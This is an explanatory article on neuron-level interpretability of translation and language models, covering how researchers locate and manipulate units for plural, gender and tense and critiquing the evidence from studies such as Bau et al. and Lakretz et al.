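# Neurons for Plural Nouns and Gendered Words in Language Models, and What Happens to Translations When They Are Changed

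## Neurons, grammatical features and the ways to intervene on them

Neural networks that translate or write text turn each word into a long list of numbers, transform that list many times, and end with a probability for every word that could come next. Some researchers look for grammar inside these networks. They search for single numbers in the internal state, called neurons or units, whose values depend on whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a word is masculine or feminine. Then they switch those neurons off, or set them to other values, and look at the output. In 2018 a group from MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute tried this on an English-to-Spanish translator. One of its members, Yonatan Belinkov, compared neurons to knobs in MIT CSAIL's *Putting neural networks under the microscope*. Later experiments used large language models, the general-purpose text predictors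 behind chatbots. It is still unclear whether there is a neuron that controls the plural, and what else in the output changes when someone alters its value.

### Units in two kinds of network

A neuron of this sort multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (Linzen and Baroni, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, 2020). Training sets the weights by adjusting them, example by example, until the network's outputs come close to the expected ones. A neuron's activation is the value it takes on a given word in a given sentence.

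Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights −1 and 2, and a nonlinear function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the network encodes "key" as (0.6, 0.4) and "keys" as (0.6, 1.2), the activation is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 on "key" and −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8 on "keys". These numbers are invented, and real word encodings have hundreds or thousands of entries. A neuron "responds to the plural" if, across many nouns, it has a higher activation on the plural than on the singular.

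The earlier experiments used recurrent networks. These read a sentence from left to right and carry forward one list of numbers, the hidden state, which has to stand for everything so far. The most common variety is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Each of its units has a memory cell and three gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every word. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, write the update like this:

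- new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate value from the current word
- output = output gate × tanh(new cell)

A neuron in an LSTM is one value of the hidden state. The model that Lakretz and colleagues studied has 1,300 neurons, in two layers of 650. The LSTM computes each neuron's value from the content of a cell, using the function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell keeps its content across any number of words, which is useful when a verb has to agree with a noun five words back.

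Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, do not use recurrence. At every word position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it the outputs of its attention heads and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head copies information from one word position to another, so it can carry the plural of "keys" to the place where the model predicts the verb. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Its neurons are the values in the middle of the block, after the nonlinear function. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of weights by its activation and adds the result to the stream. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies pythia-1b among other models. Pythia-1b is small by current standards, but it has 8,192 MLP neurons in each of its 16 layers, or 131,072 in total,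 and 128 attention heads.

Papers in this literature define "neuron" differently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for a single dimension of the output of any component, including attention heads and whole layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) excludes the residual stream and the insides of attention heads. The narrower usage is reasonable because, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the nonlinear function acts on each MLP activation separately, which encourages meaningful features to line up with single neurons. No comparable pressure makes features line up with single entries of an MLP block's output.

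### Number, gender and agreement

Grammatical number is the distinction between singular and plural. Agreement is the rule that other words change form to match, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The match depends on the structure of the sentence, so in "the length of the forewings is", one of Linzen and Baroni's examples, the verb agrees with "length" even though the plural noun "forewings" is closer. Agreement is therefore a convenient test of whether a network uses sentence structure, because a network that only copied the number of the nearest noun would get such sentences wrong.

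Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, masculine and feminine in Spanish and Italian, and articles and adjectives agree with the class. For objects the class is a convention, and nothing about keys makes the Spanish word *la llave* feminine. Personal gender is the gender of the person a word refers to. In words for people the two mostly match (*el profesor*, *la profesora*), though *la persona* is feminine whoever the person is. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, argue that only words for living beings can reveal gender bias, since an object has no gender of its own to get wrong. The distinction also matters for interventions, because changing *la profesora* to *el profesor* changes whom the sentence is about, while changing *la llave* to *el llave* only makes it ungrammatical.

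Modern English has lost nearly all of this. It shows gender in pronouns and in a few nouns such as "actress", and its one definite article, "the", covers Spanish *el*, *la*, *los* and *las*. So "I am a nurse" has two correct Italian translations, one with *un'infermiera* and one with *un infermiere*, as Rescigno and colleagues note, and nothing in the English sentence determines which to use. Even "I am happy" has to become *contenta* or *contento*. This is useful to experimenters because a choice left open in English is visible in the Italian or Spanish wording, so they can check whether changing a neuron changes it.

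Sometimes the English sentence does indicate a person's gender, but several words away from the noun. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, pair sentences such as "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because she helped clean the room" with the same sentence using "he". The pronoun refers to the housekeeper, so the Italian words for the housekeeper should differ between the two. Two sentences that differ only in the feature under study form a minimal pair. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", from Yao and colleagues, are a minimal pair for number.

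The translator has less to guess about number, because English nouns already show it. Translation is still informative, because Spanish marks number on more words. "The old keys" has one plural word in English and three in Spanish, *las llaves viejas*. If an intervention makes the noun singular but leaves the article plural, it has damaged the phrase without fully changing its number, and English output might not show this.

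### What "plural neuron" can mean

Calling something a "plural neuron" can mean that its activation correlates with plurals, that removing it makes the model worse at plurals, or, most ambitiously, that setting its activation turns singulars into plurals. These claims are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence.

Researchers can find correlations between neurons and grammatical features just by recording activations. They compare a neuron's average value on plural and singular nouns, or they train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property such as grammatical number from the activations. If the probe is linear, its weights also rank the neurons, since a neuron with a large weight contributed a lot to the classification. Linzen and Baroni caution that a probe can recover information that has no effect on the network's output. Finding plural information in a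 neuron shows that later parts of the network could use it, but researchers can only learn whether they do by intervening on the neuron.

### Four ways to interfere

When a competent model processes "The keys to the cabinet", it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. An experimenter could change the activation of the invented neuron from above on "keys" in several ways. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some collection of sentences. An exchange replaces it with the activation from the other half of the minimal pair, here the 0.2 from "key". Clamping fixes it at a value the experimenter chooses, often one typical of the opposite grammatical number or well beyond it.

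*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all of these interventions on one scale. The dose of a new value *v* is 2(*m* − *v*)/(*p* − *s*), where *s* is the neuron's natural value on the sentence itself, *p* is its natural value on the partner sentence, and *m* is the midpoint between them. In this case *s* is 1.8, *p* is 0.2 and *m* is 1.0, so the dose is 2(1.0 − *v*)/(−1.6). A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between singular and plural, and −1 is a complete swap.

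| Intervention on "keys" | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | +1 |
| Mean ablation, half of the reference nouns plural | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, a quarter of them plural | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Exchange with "key" | 0.2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.25 |
| Clamping at −1.4 | −1.4 | −3 |

On the plural sentence, zero ablation changes the neuron more than a full swap does. On the singular sentence, it gives a dose of +1.25, which makes the neuron slightly more singular than it already was. An experimenter who zeroed the neuron would see the model get worse at plurals but not at singulars, and might wrongly conclude that the neuron matters only for plurals. The difference comes from where zero happens to lie relative to the neuron's singular and plural activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out more generally that an activation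 of zero has no special meaning. Zeroing also deletes everything else the neuron carried, including any information that helped mark the word as a noun.

Mean ablation is gentler. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes it as deleting the information that varies across the chosen sentences and preserving what is constant. Its effect therefore depends on which sentences are chosen, as the table's two rows for mean ablation illustrate. Both kinds of ablation test whether a behaviour survives losing information. If the output flips, the replacement value may have caused this by accident, so the flip is weak evidence that the neuron can set the plural.

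An exchange is the more precise intervention, because the two sentences differ only in number and so the inserted value differs mostly in what depends on number. It bears directly on the claim that a neuron sets the plural. Yao and colleagues define two measures based on the agreement gap, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. Necessity is the share of that gap that disappears under mean ablation. Sufficiency is the shift that an exchange produces, divided by the shift from actually changing the noun. Suppose the gap in favour of "are" is 3 after "keys" and −3 after "key". If mean ablation lowers the 3 to 1.5, necessity is 50%. If an exchange lowers it to 0, sufficiency is also 50%, and the model is undecided between "is" and "are". When the gap is symmetrical, as it is here, sufficiency must exceed 50% before the typical verb flips,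 so a set of neurons can score fairly high without changing the output.

Clamping is the obvious way to control a translator, since it needs no partner sentence, but it is also the easiest intervention to overdo. The invented neuron cannot reach −1.4 by itself, because its nonlinear function turns every negative sum into zero, so the rest of the network never received that value in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite experiments that multiplied values by up to 15. They worry that unnatural states can activate pathways that are inactive in normal use, so that the expected word appears for the wrong reason. Exchange does not fully avoid this problem. In the paper's simplest example, the natural states fill a circle of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate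 of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from its center, even though each coordinate occurs in a natural state.

Each of these interventions needs a control. Removing any neurons takes some capacity from a network, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the damage done by removing a random set of the same size and composition. They also compare the damage with that from removing neurons that belong to other tasks. An equivalent test for grammar would check that changing a set of plural neurons affects number more than changing random neurons does, and that it leaves tense and vocabulary unchanged.

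### One neuron or many

Finding and changing a plural feature is simplest if a single neuron encodes it. Neuroscientists half-jokingly call such a neuron a grandmother cell, after an imagined brain cell that fires only for one's grandmother. Lakretz and colleagues distinguish local, sparse and distributed coding by the fraction of units that carry a piece of information. In distributed coding, a feature is a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of many neurons, and no single neuron stands for it. Some distributed coding is to be expected because, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out, a network that has to represent more independent concepts than it has neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron. Neurons then take on several unrelated meanings, and how much this hinders the search for a plural neuron is in dispute. But number and gender come up in almost every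 sentence, so they are plausible candidates for having their own neurons, if any features do.

Researchers mostly work with clusters, meaning sets of neurons selected because they respond to or affect the same grammatical feature. A cluster is usually the top of a ranking, so it does not require a clustering algorithm. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the best possible set would require ablating every combination of neurons, which is infeasible because 1,300 neurons have 2^1300 combinations. Ranking avoids this search, but it can fill a cluster with neurons that duplicate one another, and the experimenter has to choose where to cut off the list.

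Duplication can also make exchange and ablation give different results. If several neurons each carry enough of the contrast between singular and plural, exchanging any one of them can change the verb's number, while ablating any one changes little because the others remain. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem in real networks, where backup components do more once the main one is gone, so ablation understates the main one's importance.

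Information can also be spread thinly across many neurons. Suppose ten neurons contribute equally to a gap of 3 in favour of "are" after a plural noun, and contribute the opposite amounts after a singular noun. Mean ablation of one neuron, with as many singular as plural nouns in the average, reduces the gap to 2.7. Exchanging its value for the one it has after a singular noun reduces the gap to 2.4. Neither changes the verb, so a search that tested neurons one at a time would probably find that none of them mattered. Exchanging five neurons reduces the gap to zero, and exchanging six changes the verb to "is".

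## Changing number, gender and tense in an English-to-Spanish translator

The MIT and Qatar group carried out the first direct test of these ideas on a translation system in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2019). The group looked for neurons with a grammatical meaning, erased large groups of neurons to see what the translator lost, and set a few neurons to new values to see whether the Spanish output changed number, gender or tense. It used LSTMs, which transformers have since replaced in translation. But later researchers adopted the group's method of choosing new values, so the method's weak points are still relevant.

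Each translator has an encoder, which reads the English sentence and produces a list of 500 numbers for every word, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives the decoder a weighted mixture of the encoder's lists, in which the English words most relevant to the next Spanish word usually have the most weight. In this section, a neuron is one of the 500 numbers from the upper of the encoder's two layers. An experimenter can change a neuron for the word "parties" alone and then let the decoder write the translation.

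### Neurons that several translators share

The group trained three models to translate English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three more that only copied English, for a total of 18. Each model learned from 500,000 sentences of United Nations documents, and the three models for a language learned from different parts of the collection. Since every encoder took English as input, the researchers could feed the same text to all 18 models and compare their neurons word by word.

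They guessed that if separately trained models each develop a neuron with nearly the same pattern of activations, the pattern is probably useful for translating. Their main score for neuron *i* of model *m* is

MaxCorr(*i*, *m*) = max |ρ(neuron *i* of *m*, neuron *j* of *m′*)|

where the maximum runs over every neuron *j* of every other model *m′*. The correlation ρ is 1 when two neurons rise and fall together across the words of the text, −1 when one rises as the other falls, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. The formula ignores the sign because training settles it arbitrarily. One neuron in an English-to-Arabic model was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. Its closest counterpart in one of the French models had a correlation of −0.69 with it, so that neuron followed tense too, but upside down.

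MaxCorr needs no grammatical labels, so the researchers ranked the neurons first and then looked at what the top ones responded to. In one English-to-Spanish model, the top two mostly tracked a word's position in the sentence. Neuron 120, ranked 13th, detected plural nouns better than any other neuron in the model. Its F1 score was 0.85, where 1 means that a detector finds every plural noun and flags nothing else.

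Neuron 269, just below it, was strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures" and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects". The Spanish words for the first group (*islas*, *actividades* and *medidas*) are feminine, while those for the second (*estados*, *principios* and *aspectos*) are masculine. English grammar doesn't distinguish the two groups, and the encoder only reads English, but it had learned the gender of each noun's usual Spanish translation, presumably because this helps the decoder pick the right article. The identity of the English word accounts for 80% of the variation in the neuron's value, so the neuron works rather like a dictionary that lists each noun's gender.

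The tense neuron was less selective. It detected irregular past forms such as "held", but it was also weakly positive on nouns like "videos" and "punishments". The models built each word's encoding from its letters, and the neuron probably responded to these nouns because they end in "s" like present-tense verbs. Bau and colleagues suggest that tense neurons emerge in models that translate and not in models that copy, since the copying models had much lower correlations with this neuron. Their figures only partly support this. In one of the three copying models, the neuron closest to this one was that model's best tense detector, and its F1 of 0.51 was higher than the corresponding scores in several of the translators.

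Word position alone can also produce a high correlation between models. Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, found strong correlations in an English-to-German transformer even between its activations on real sentences and on random words in sequences of the same length. The transformer receives each word's position as part of its input, whereas an LSTM has to compute it, so the result does not carry over directly to LSTMs. Still, the top two neurons in the English-to-Spanish ranking also tracked position, so a high MaxCorr score is only weak evidence that a neuron tracks grammar.

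### Erasing fifty neurons

To check that the ranking picked out neurons the translator used, the group ran the encoder as usual, set some neurons to zero on every word, and ran the decoder on the result. They measured the damage in BLEU, which scores a system's translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation. BLEU counts how many of the system's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the human version, and it lowers the score of translations that are too short.

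Erasing the 50 top-ranked neurons out of 500 lowered an English-to-Spanish model's score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. In a companion paper by the same six researchers, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) found a similar contrast with about 2,000 neurons per model: erasing the top 50 lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, and erasing the bottom 50 by only half a point. They also tried ranking neurons by how much they varied within a single model. Erasing the top neurons on that list did less harm, so comparing models does help identify the important neurons.

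Erasing the top-ranked neurons hurt translation much more than erasing the bottom-ranked ones, which served as the control, but the test measured only overall translation quality. The top of the list mixes position neurons with neurons for conjunctions, punctuation, adjectives, plurals and gender, and losing information about word order could by itself ruin a translation. Bau and colleagues don't report erasing only the number neurons and counting the missing plurals, so this experiment doesn't show whether neuron 120 was necessary for producing plurals.

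They also ranked directions, as well as single neurons, by how well they matched between models. Erasing five directions lowered the score by about 15 points, nearly as much as erasing 50 single neurons. The top directions mostly identified particular words. So some of the information the decoder most depended on was spread over many neurons, even though one neuron in the model detected plurals well.

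### Choosing the new value

For the control experiments the researchers followed a procedure of five steps:

1. Label the words of a set of English sentences and their Spanish translations for the property, for example singular or plural, using the language-processing software spaCy.
2. Match each English word to the Spanish word that translates it, using an automatic alignment program.
3. For each encoder neuron, predict the property of the Spanish word from the neuron's value on the English word. The predictor fits one bell curve to the neuron's values for singulars and one for plurals, then picks the likelier. Rank the neurons by how well this works.
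4. On every word that has the starting property, set the top *k* neurons to a new value α, and translate the sentence again.
5. Label and align the new translation. The change succeeds if the English word now matches a Spanish word with the desired property.

The third step selects neurons using grammatical labels, not MaxCorr. It selects them for predicting the Spanish word, and these may not be the neurons the decoder uses. The labelled sentences come from the development set, which researchers keep out of training and use for choosing settings. The group mentions no other sentences for the control experiments. If they used the same sentences to choose the neurons and the best new value and then to measure success, the success rates are somewhat optimistic.

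The new value is

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average on words with the property to change from, μ₂ is its average on words with the property to change to, and β sets the strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron averages −0.3 on words with plural translations and 0.2 on words with singular ones. To turn plurals into singulars, μ₁ is −0.3 and μ₂ is 0.2, so α = −0.3 − 0.5β. The last column below gives the dose on the scale introduced earlier, for a word whose natural value is exactly −0.3. It works out at 1 + 2β.

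| β | α | Compared with natural values | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | Well beyond the average plural | +3 |
| 0 | −0.3 | The average plural | +1 |
| −0.5 | −0.05 | Halfway between the averages | 0 |
| −1 | 0.2 | The average singular | −1 |
| −2 | 0.7 | Well beyond the average singular | −3 |

With these definitions, a positive β pushes the neuron the wrong way and makes a plural more plural. The first version of the paper, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), has the same formula and definitions as the conference version. Either the group used negative values of β, or the description swaps "from" and "to". The group probably intended μ₁ to be the average for the target property, so that β = 0 gives a typical singular and positive values overshoot it. This does not undermine the results, because the group tried a range of values for α and reported which worked, but anyone who copies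 the formula should check the sign.

Later papers write the formula so that it moves the neuron's value towards the target. Patel and colleagues subtract a multiple of the difference (source average minus target average). Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, add a multiple of the reverse difference (target average minus source average). Both shift the neuron's current value, which preserves the differences between one plural noun and another. The 2018 method overwrites it with the same value for every plural noun, which deletes whatever else the neuron carried about the word.

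### How often the output changed

Tense was the easiest to control. In the English-to-Spanish model, changing a single neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, each reached by changing five neurons. Changing more did not help.

For tense, the group also counted what happened in the failures:

| Attempted change | Desired tense only | Original tense only | Both | Neither | Total |
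|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 820 | 85 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 |
| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 |

The verb kept its original tense in only 7% of the attempts to change past into present and 8% of the attempts to change present into past. In most failures, the alignment program matched the English verb to no past or present verb. This happened in 25% of the attempts in one direction and 42% in the other. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success because the original tense is gone. That description is generous, since the decoder may have replaced the verb with a noun or an infinitive, or dropped it, or the alignment program may have failed to find it. Some of these outputs could be good Spanish and others could be badly broken, but the counts do not separate them.

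The tense result is more credible because it works in both directions. If a large change to any neuron made the decoder default to the present tense, the first row would look much the same, but the second would not contain 1,586 changes to the past.

At the best setting for tense, translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points. The group also plotted the loss for number and gender but gave no figures. BLEU is an awkward measure here because it compares the output with a human translation that still has the original tense, number and gender. If the human version is *las partes interesadas* ("the interested parties") and the intervention produces a correct singular, *la parte interesada*, the two share no words, so the singular scores no better than gibberish. Some of the 2-point loss must therefore come from changes the researchers wanted, but the score doesn't show how much.

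The group conjectured that number and gender were harder to change than tense because they are more distributed. This may be right, but changing more than five neurons brought no improvement, and it ought to have helped if many neurons each contribute a little. Perhaps the neurons further down the list predicted number without affecting the decoder, or perhaps the harm from overwriting them cancelled the benefit. The group's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. For gender, there is also a simpler explanation that has to do with Spanish rather than the network.

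### A new gender by way of a new noun

The group published a few example translations, which they describe as cherry-picked. The first uses a neuron that is negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones. They set this neuron to different values on the word "parties" in "The interested parties".

| Value on "parties" | Spanish output | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | "open particular", both words plural |
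| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | "interested observations" |
| −0.25, −0.125 and 0 | Las partes interesadas | "the interested parties" |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | "the interested party" |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | "interested matter" |
| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | "great useful" |

At 0.125, the translation is exactly right. The researchers changed one value for one English word, and the Spanish article, noun and adjective all became singular. They attribute this to the decoder, which has learned which Spanish words go together and so produces a consistent phrase once the noun changes.

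This works only in a narrow range, though. At 0 the phrase is still plural, and at 0.25 "parties" has become "matter" and the article has disappeared. At 0.5 the output is singular but nonsensical. The fifth step of the procedure checks only the number of the matching Spanish word, so *Gran útil* could count as a success if the alignment program matched "parties" to either word. The 37% for number may therefore include outputs that are unacceptable as translations.

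The gender example uses the same phrase but a different neuron, which is negative on masculine nouns and positive on feminine ones. At 0 and 0.25 the output is the feminine *Las partes interesadas*. At −0.25 and −0.5 it becomes the masculine *Los partidos interados*. (*Interados* is not a Spanish word. The correct form is *interesados*.) *Partidos* is a different noun from *partes*, not its masculine form. It usually means political parties, whereas *partes* are the parties to a dispute or a contract. The intervention made the phrase masculine by switching to the other sense of the English word "parties", which would be a mistranslation in a UN document.

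In the second gender example, the change is more benign because either noun works. The model translates "Questions relating to information" as *Cuestiones relativas a la información* when the neuron is between −0.5 and 0.5, and as *Temas relativos a la información* at −1. *Cuestiones* is feminine and *temas*, "topics", is masculine. The adjective changes with the noun, from *relativas* to *relativos*, while *la información* correctly keeps its own gender. Bau and colleagues describe the changes in both examples as between "synonyms", which fits *temas* much better than *partidos*.

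Almost every Spanish noun has a singular and a plural, but a noun for a thing normally has only one gender. *Cuestión* has no masculine form, so the decoder can only make the phrase masculine and keep it grammatical by choosing another noun. Many English words have no second Spanish translation of the opposite gender. This limits the success rate for gender regardless of how the network stores it, and the limit may not be far above 21%. The gap between 37% for number and 21% for gender is therefore poor evidence that gender is more distributed than number.

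In later experiments on language models, Antverg and Belinkov used a stricter test, counting a change as a success only if the new word had the same lemma, or dictionary form, as the old one. Changing *partes* to *parte* passes this test, but changing *partes* to *partidos* or *cuestiones* to *temas* does not.

To change tense, the group sometimes had to set a neuron far outside its normal range. In the sentence "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", they changed a tense neuron on "supported". The French verb went from past to present at −20 and the Arabic verb at 10, but the Chinese sentence changed only at −50. An LSTM neuron can only produce values between −1 and 1 by itself, so the Chinese setting is at least fifty times larger in magnitude than any value the decoder received in training. At that setting, the decoder added *zhèngzài* (正在), which marks an action in progress,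 so the sentence now means that the committee is supporting the efforts. Chinese does not usually mark tense, and an expression for ongoing action is about its closest equivalent to the English present. In Arabic, the end of the sentence also changed, becoming "the efforts that the authorities invest".

The neuron's natural value gave the past tense *apoyó*, setting it to −3 gave the imperfect *apoyaba* ("was supporting" or "used to support"), and setting it to 0 gave the present *apoya*. Zeroing this neuron therefore changed the tense, whereas zeroing the number neuron on "parties" left the noun plural. An ablation study that only set neurons to zero would have missed the effect of the number neuron, which can change the translation at a suitable value.

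### The missing control and the press account

Bau and colleagues describe no control in which they clamped randomly chosen neurons to equally unusual values. This is a serious gap for gender. A strong push on almost any neuron might make the decoder choose a different noun, and since Spanish nouns are either masculine or feminine, many of the replacements would have the opposite gender by chance. The 21% success rate therefore means little without the rate for random neurons. The concern is weaker for number, because the example shows an orderly change from plural to singular as the value rises, and weakest for tense, where one neuron changed the tense in both directions.

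Patel and colleagues did run such controls when they tried to turn passive sentences into active ones in their English-to-German transformer. Shifting the neurons in random directions worked much worse than shifting them towards their average values on active sentences, but choosing the neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them by rank. A successful intervention therefore does not by itself prove that the ranking found the right neurons. The researchers had to change at least half of the encoder's neurons to get a clear effect, so the distinction between active and passive is probably far more spread out than tense was in the LSTM. Their result does not show that five random neurons would have changed the gender of *partes*.

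MIT CSAIL's account of this work was more encouraging than the paper. It reported that the researchers had changed past to present "with 67 percent accuracy" and the gender of words with 21 percent, and it called the experiments preliminary. It omitted the 37% for number and the 49% for changing present to past. "Accuracy" is misleading here because it suggests that the translations were correct, when the procedure checked only one property of one word. The article was about the companion paper by Dalvi and colleagues, which mentions only the control of tense and refers to Bau's paper for details, but the figures for number and gender appear on their conference poster.

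The article also placed the 21% next to a discussion of gender bias, with the example that "doctor" often becomes masculine in Spanish and "nurse" feminine. The paper has a similar motivation and cites Google Translate, which at the time turned a Turkish sentence with a genderless pronoun into "he is a doctor" and the equivalent one about a nurse into "she is a nurse". But the group reported no separate results for words for people, such as a change from *el médico* to *la médica*, so the 21% does not show that the researchers corrected a fifth of such stereotyped translations. The published examples are about parties and questions, and the gender neuron in the catalogue stood out for its values on islands, measures and principles. These nouns have only grammatical gender.

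## Singular, plural and gender units in recurrent language models

The translator experiments showed that a single neuron can change the number of a Spanish noun, but they did not show how a network carries number from one word to another. Lakretz and colleagues worked this out in some detail for an LSTM language model that reads English and predicts the next word. A unit here is one value of the LSTM's hidden state, as in the translator. They found one unit that carries the plural from a subject to its verb, another that carries the singular, and a third that follows the sentence's structure and controls when the number units can change.

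### Removing each unit in turn

Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained the model on English Wikipedia, without training it specifically on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues tested it on templates such as "The boy greets the guy" and "The boy near the car greets the guy". They made each noun singular or plural, with 600 sentences for each combination. Linguists call a noun like "car" an attractor, because it can pull the verb into the wrong form. The model read each sentence up to the verb and was scored as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

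The researchers then repeated the tests with each of the 1,300 units set to zero in turn. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around 50% on the difficult sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Test sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
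| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |

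Lakretz and colleagues call unit 776 the plural unit and unit 988 the singular unit, because removing 776 seriously reduces accuracy only when the subject is plural, and removing 988 only when it is singular. Removing either has little effect in "The boys greet", or when one or two adverbs come before the verb. The effect is larger when the verb is further from its subject, especially when an attractor comes between them. Removing the plural unit also lowered accuracy on a large set of real sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%.

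### How the plural reaches the verb

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates and memory cells of both units while the model read sentences like "The boys near the car greet". The next table follows the plural unit through this sentence. Its values are invented to illustrate the pattern they found, with the new cell values calculated from the others using the LSTM's update rule.

| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate value | New cell value |
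|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.05 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.05 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.05 |

At "boys", the forget gate drops to 0 and clears the cell, while the input gate lets in a negative value, which encodes the plural in this unit. The forget gate then stays at 1, so the cell keeps its content. The input gate is still slightly open at "near" but then closes, so "car" cannot overwrite the plural. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the slight opening helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", where the second noun determines the number.

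After "car", the model predicts the verb. The output gate opens, and the unit's output is tanh(−1.05), or −0.78. To score each possible next word, the model multiplies the outputs of the second layer's units by weights and adds up the results. Suppose the plural unit has a weight of −2 for "greet" and 2 for "greets". It then raises the score of "greet" by 1.56 and lowers that of "greets" by the same amount. The difference of 3.12 makes "greet" about 23 times as likely, relative to "greets", as it would be without this unit.

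The singular unit contributes little to this sentence because its input gate opens only for singular subjects. The two number units also inhibit each other. When one is strongly negative, its connections push the other's gates towards zero.

This coding explains why removing each unit hurts agreement for only one grammatical number. The plural unit is strongly negative after a plural subject and close to zero after a singular one, so setting it to zero deletes the plural signal but barely affects singular sentences. The damage was one-sided for the same reason in the earlier example of the invented neuron. Giving the plural unit its plural value in a singular sentence might well turn "greets" into "greet".

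The researchers also looked for what keeps the input gate shut until the verb arrives. They trained a linear probe to predict how deep each word is in the grammatical structure of its sentence. Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in this probe. Its cell value is high from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when another verb comes between them.

Unit 1150's connections fit this role. Its weights to the forget gates of the plural and singular units are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above average, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored values. When it turns negative after "greet", it pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can store the number of a new subject. Lakretz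 and colleagues call these two signals the "remember flag" and the "update flag".

The evidence is less direct for this syntax unit than for the number units. Removing all the units with large weights in the probe did more damage on sentences with attractors than removing random sets of the same size, though the difference was only marginally significant for "The boys near the car greet" (p = 0.052). Removing unit 1150 alone did not have the drastic effect of removing unit 776 or 988, so other units probably help control the gates.

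### Short-range units and nested sentences

The network can still get agreement right in short sentences after losing a number unit because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from the rest of the network just after the subject, then applied it to later words. It worked for a few words, but its answers reversed at the attractor, "car", because the rest of the network now encoded the number of "car" instead of "boys".

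The researchers identified ten of these short-range units, and removing them harmed performance on the short sentences. These units are probably also why, without the plural unit, the model gets 78.3% right after "The boys near the cars" but only 48.0% after "The boys near the car". When the intact model made errors, the long-range units almost always encoded the right grammatical number, so interference from the short-range units may have caused the errors.

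A network with so few long-range units should have trouble when it has to track the number of two subjects at once. Take "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When the model has to predict "holds", the plural unit is still storing the number of "keys", and the short-range units are storing the number of "cabinets". Both favour the incorrect form "hold". The outer verb, "are", should be easier despite being further from its subject. Linzen and Baroni explain the difficulty of such sentences in the same way.

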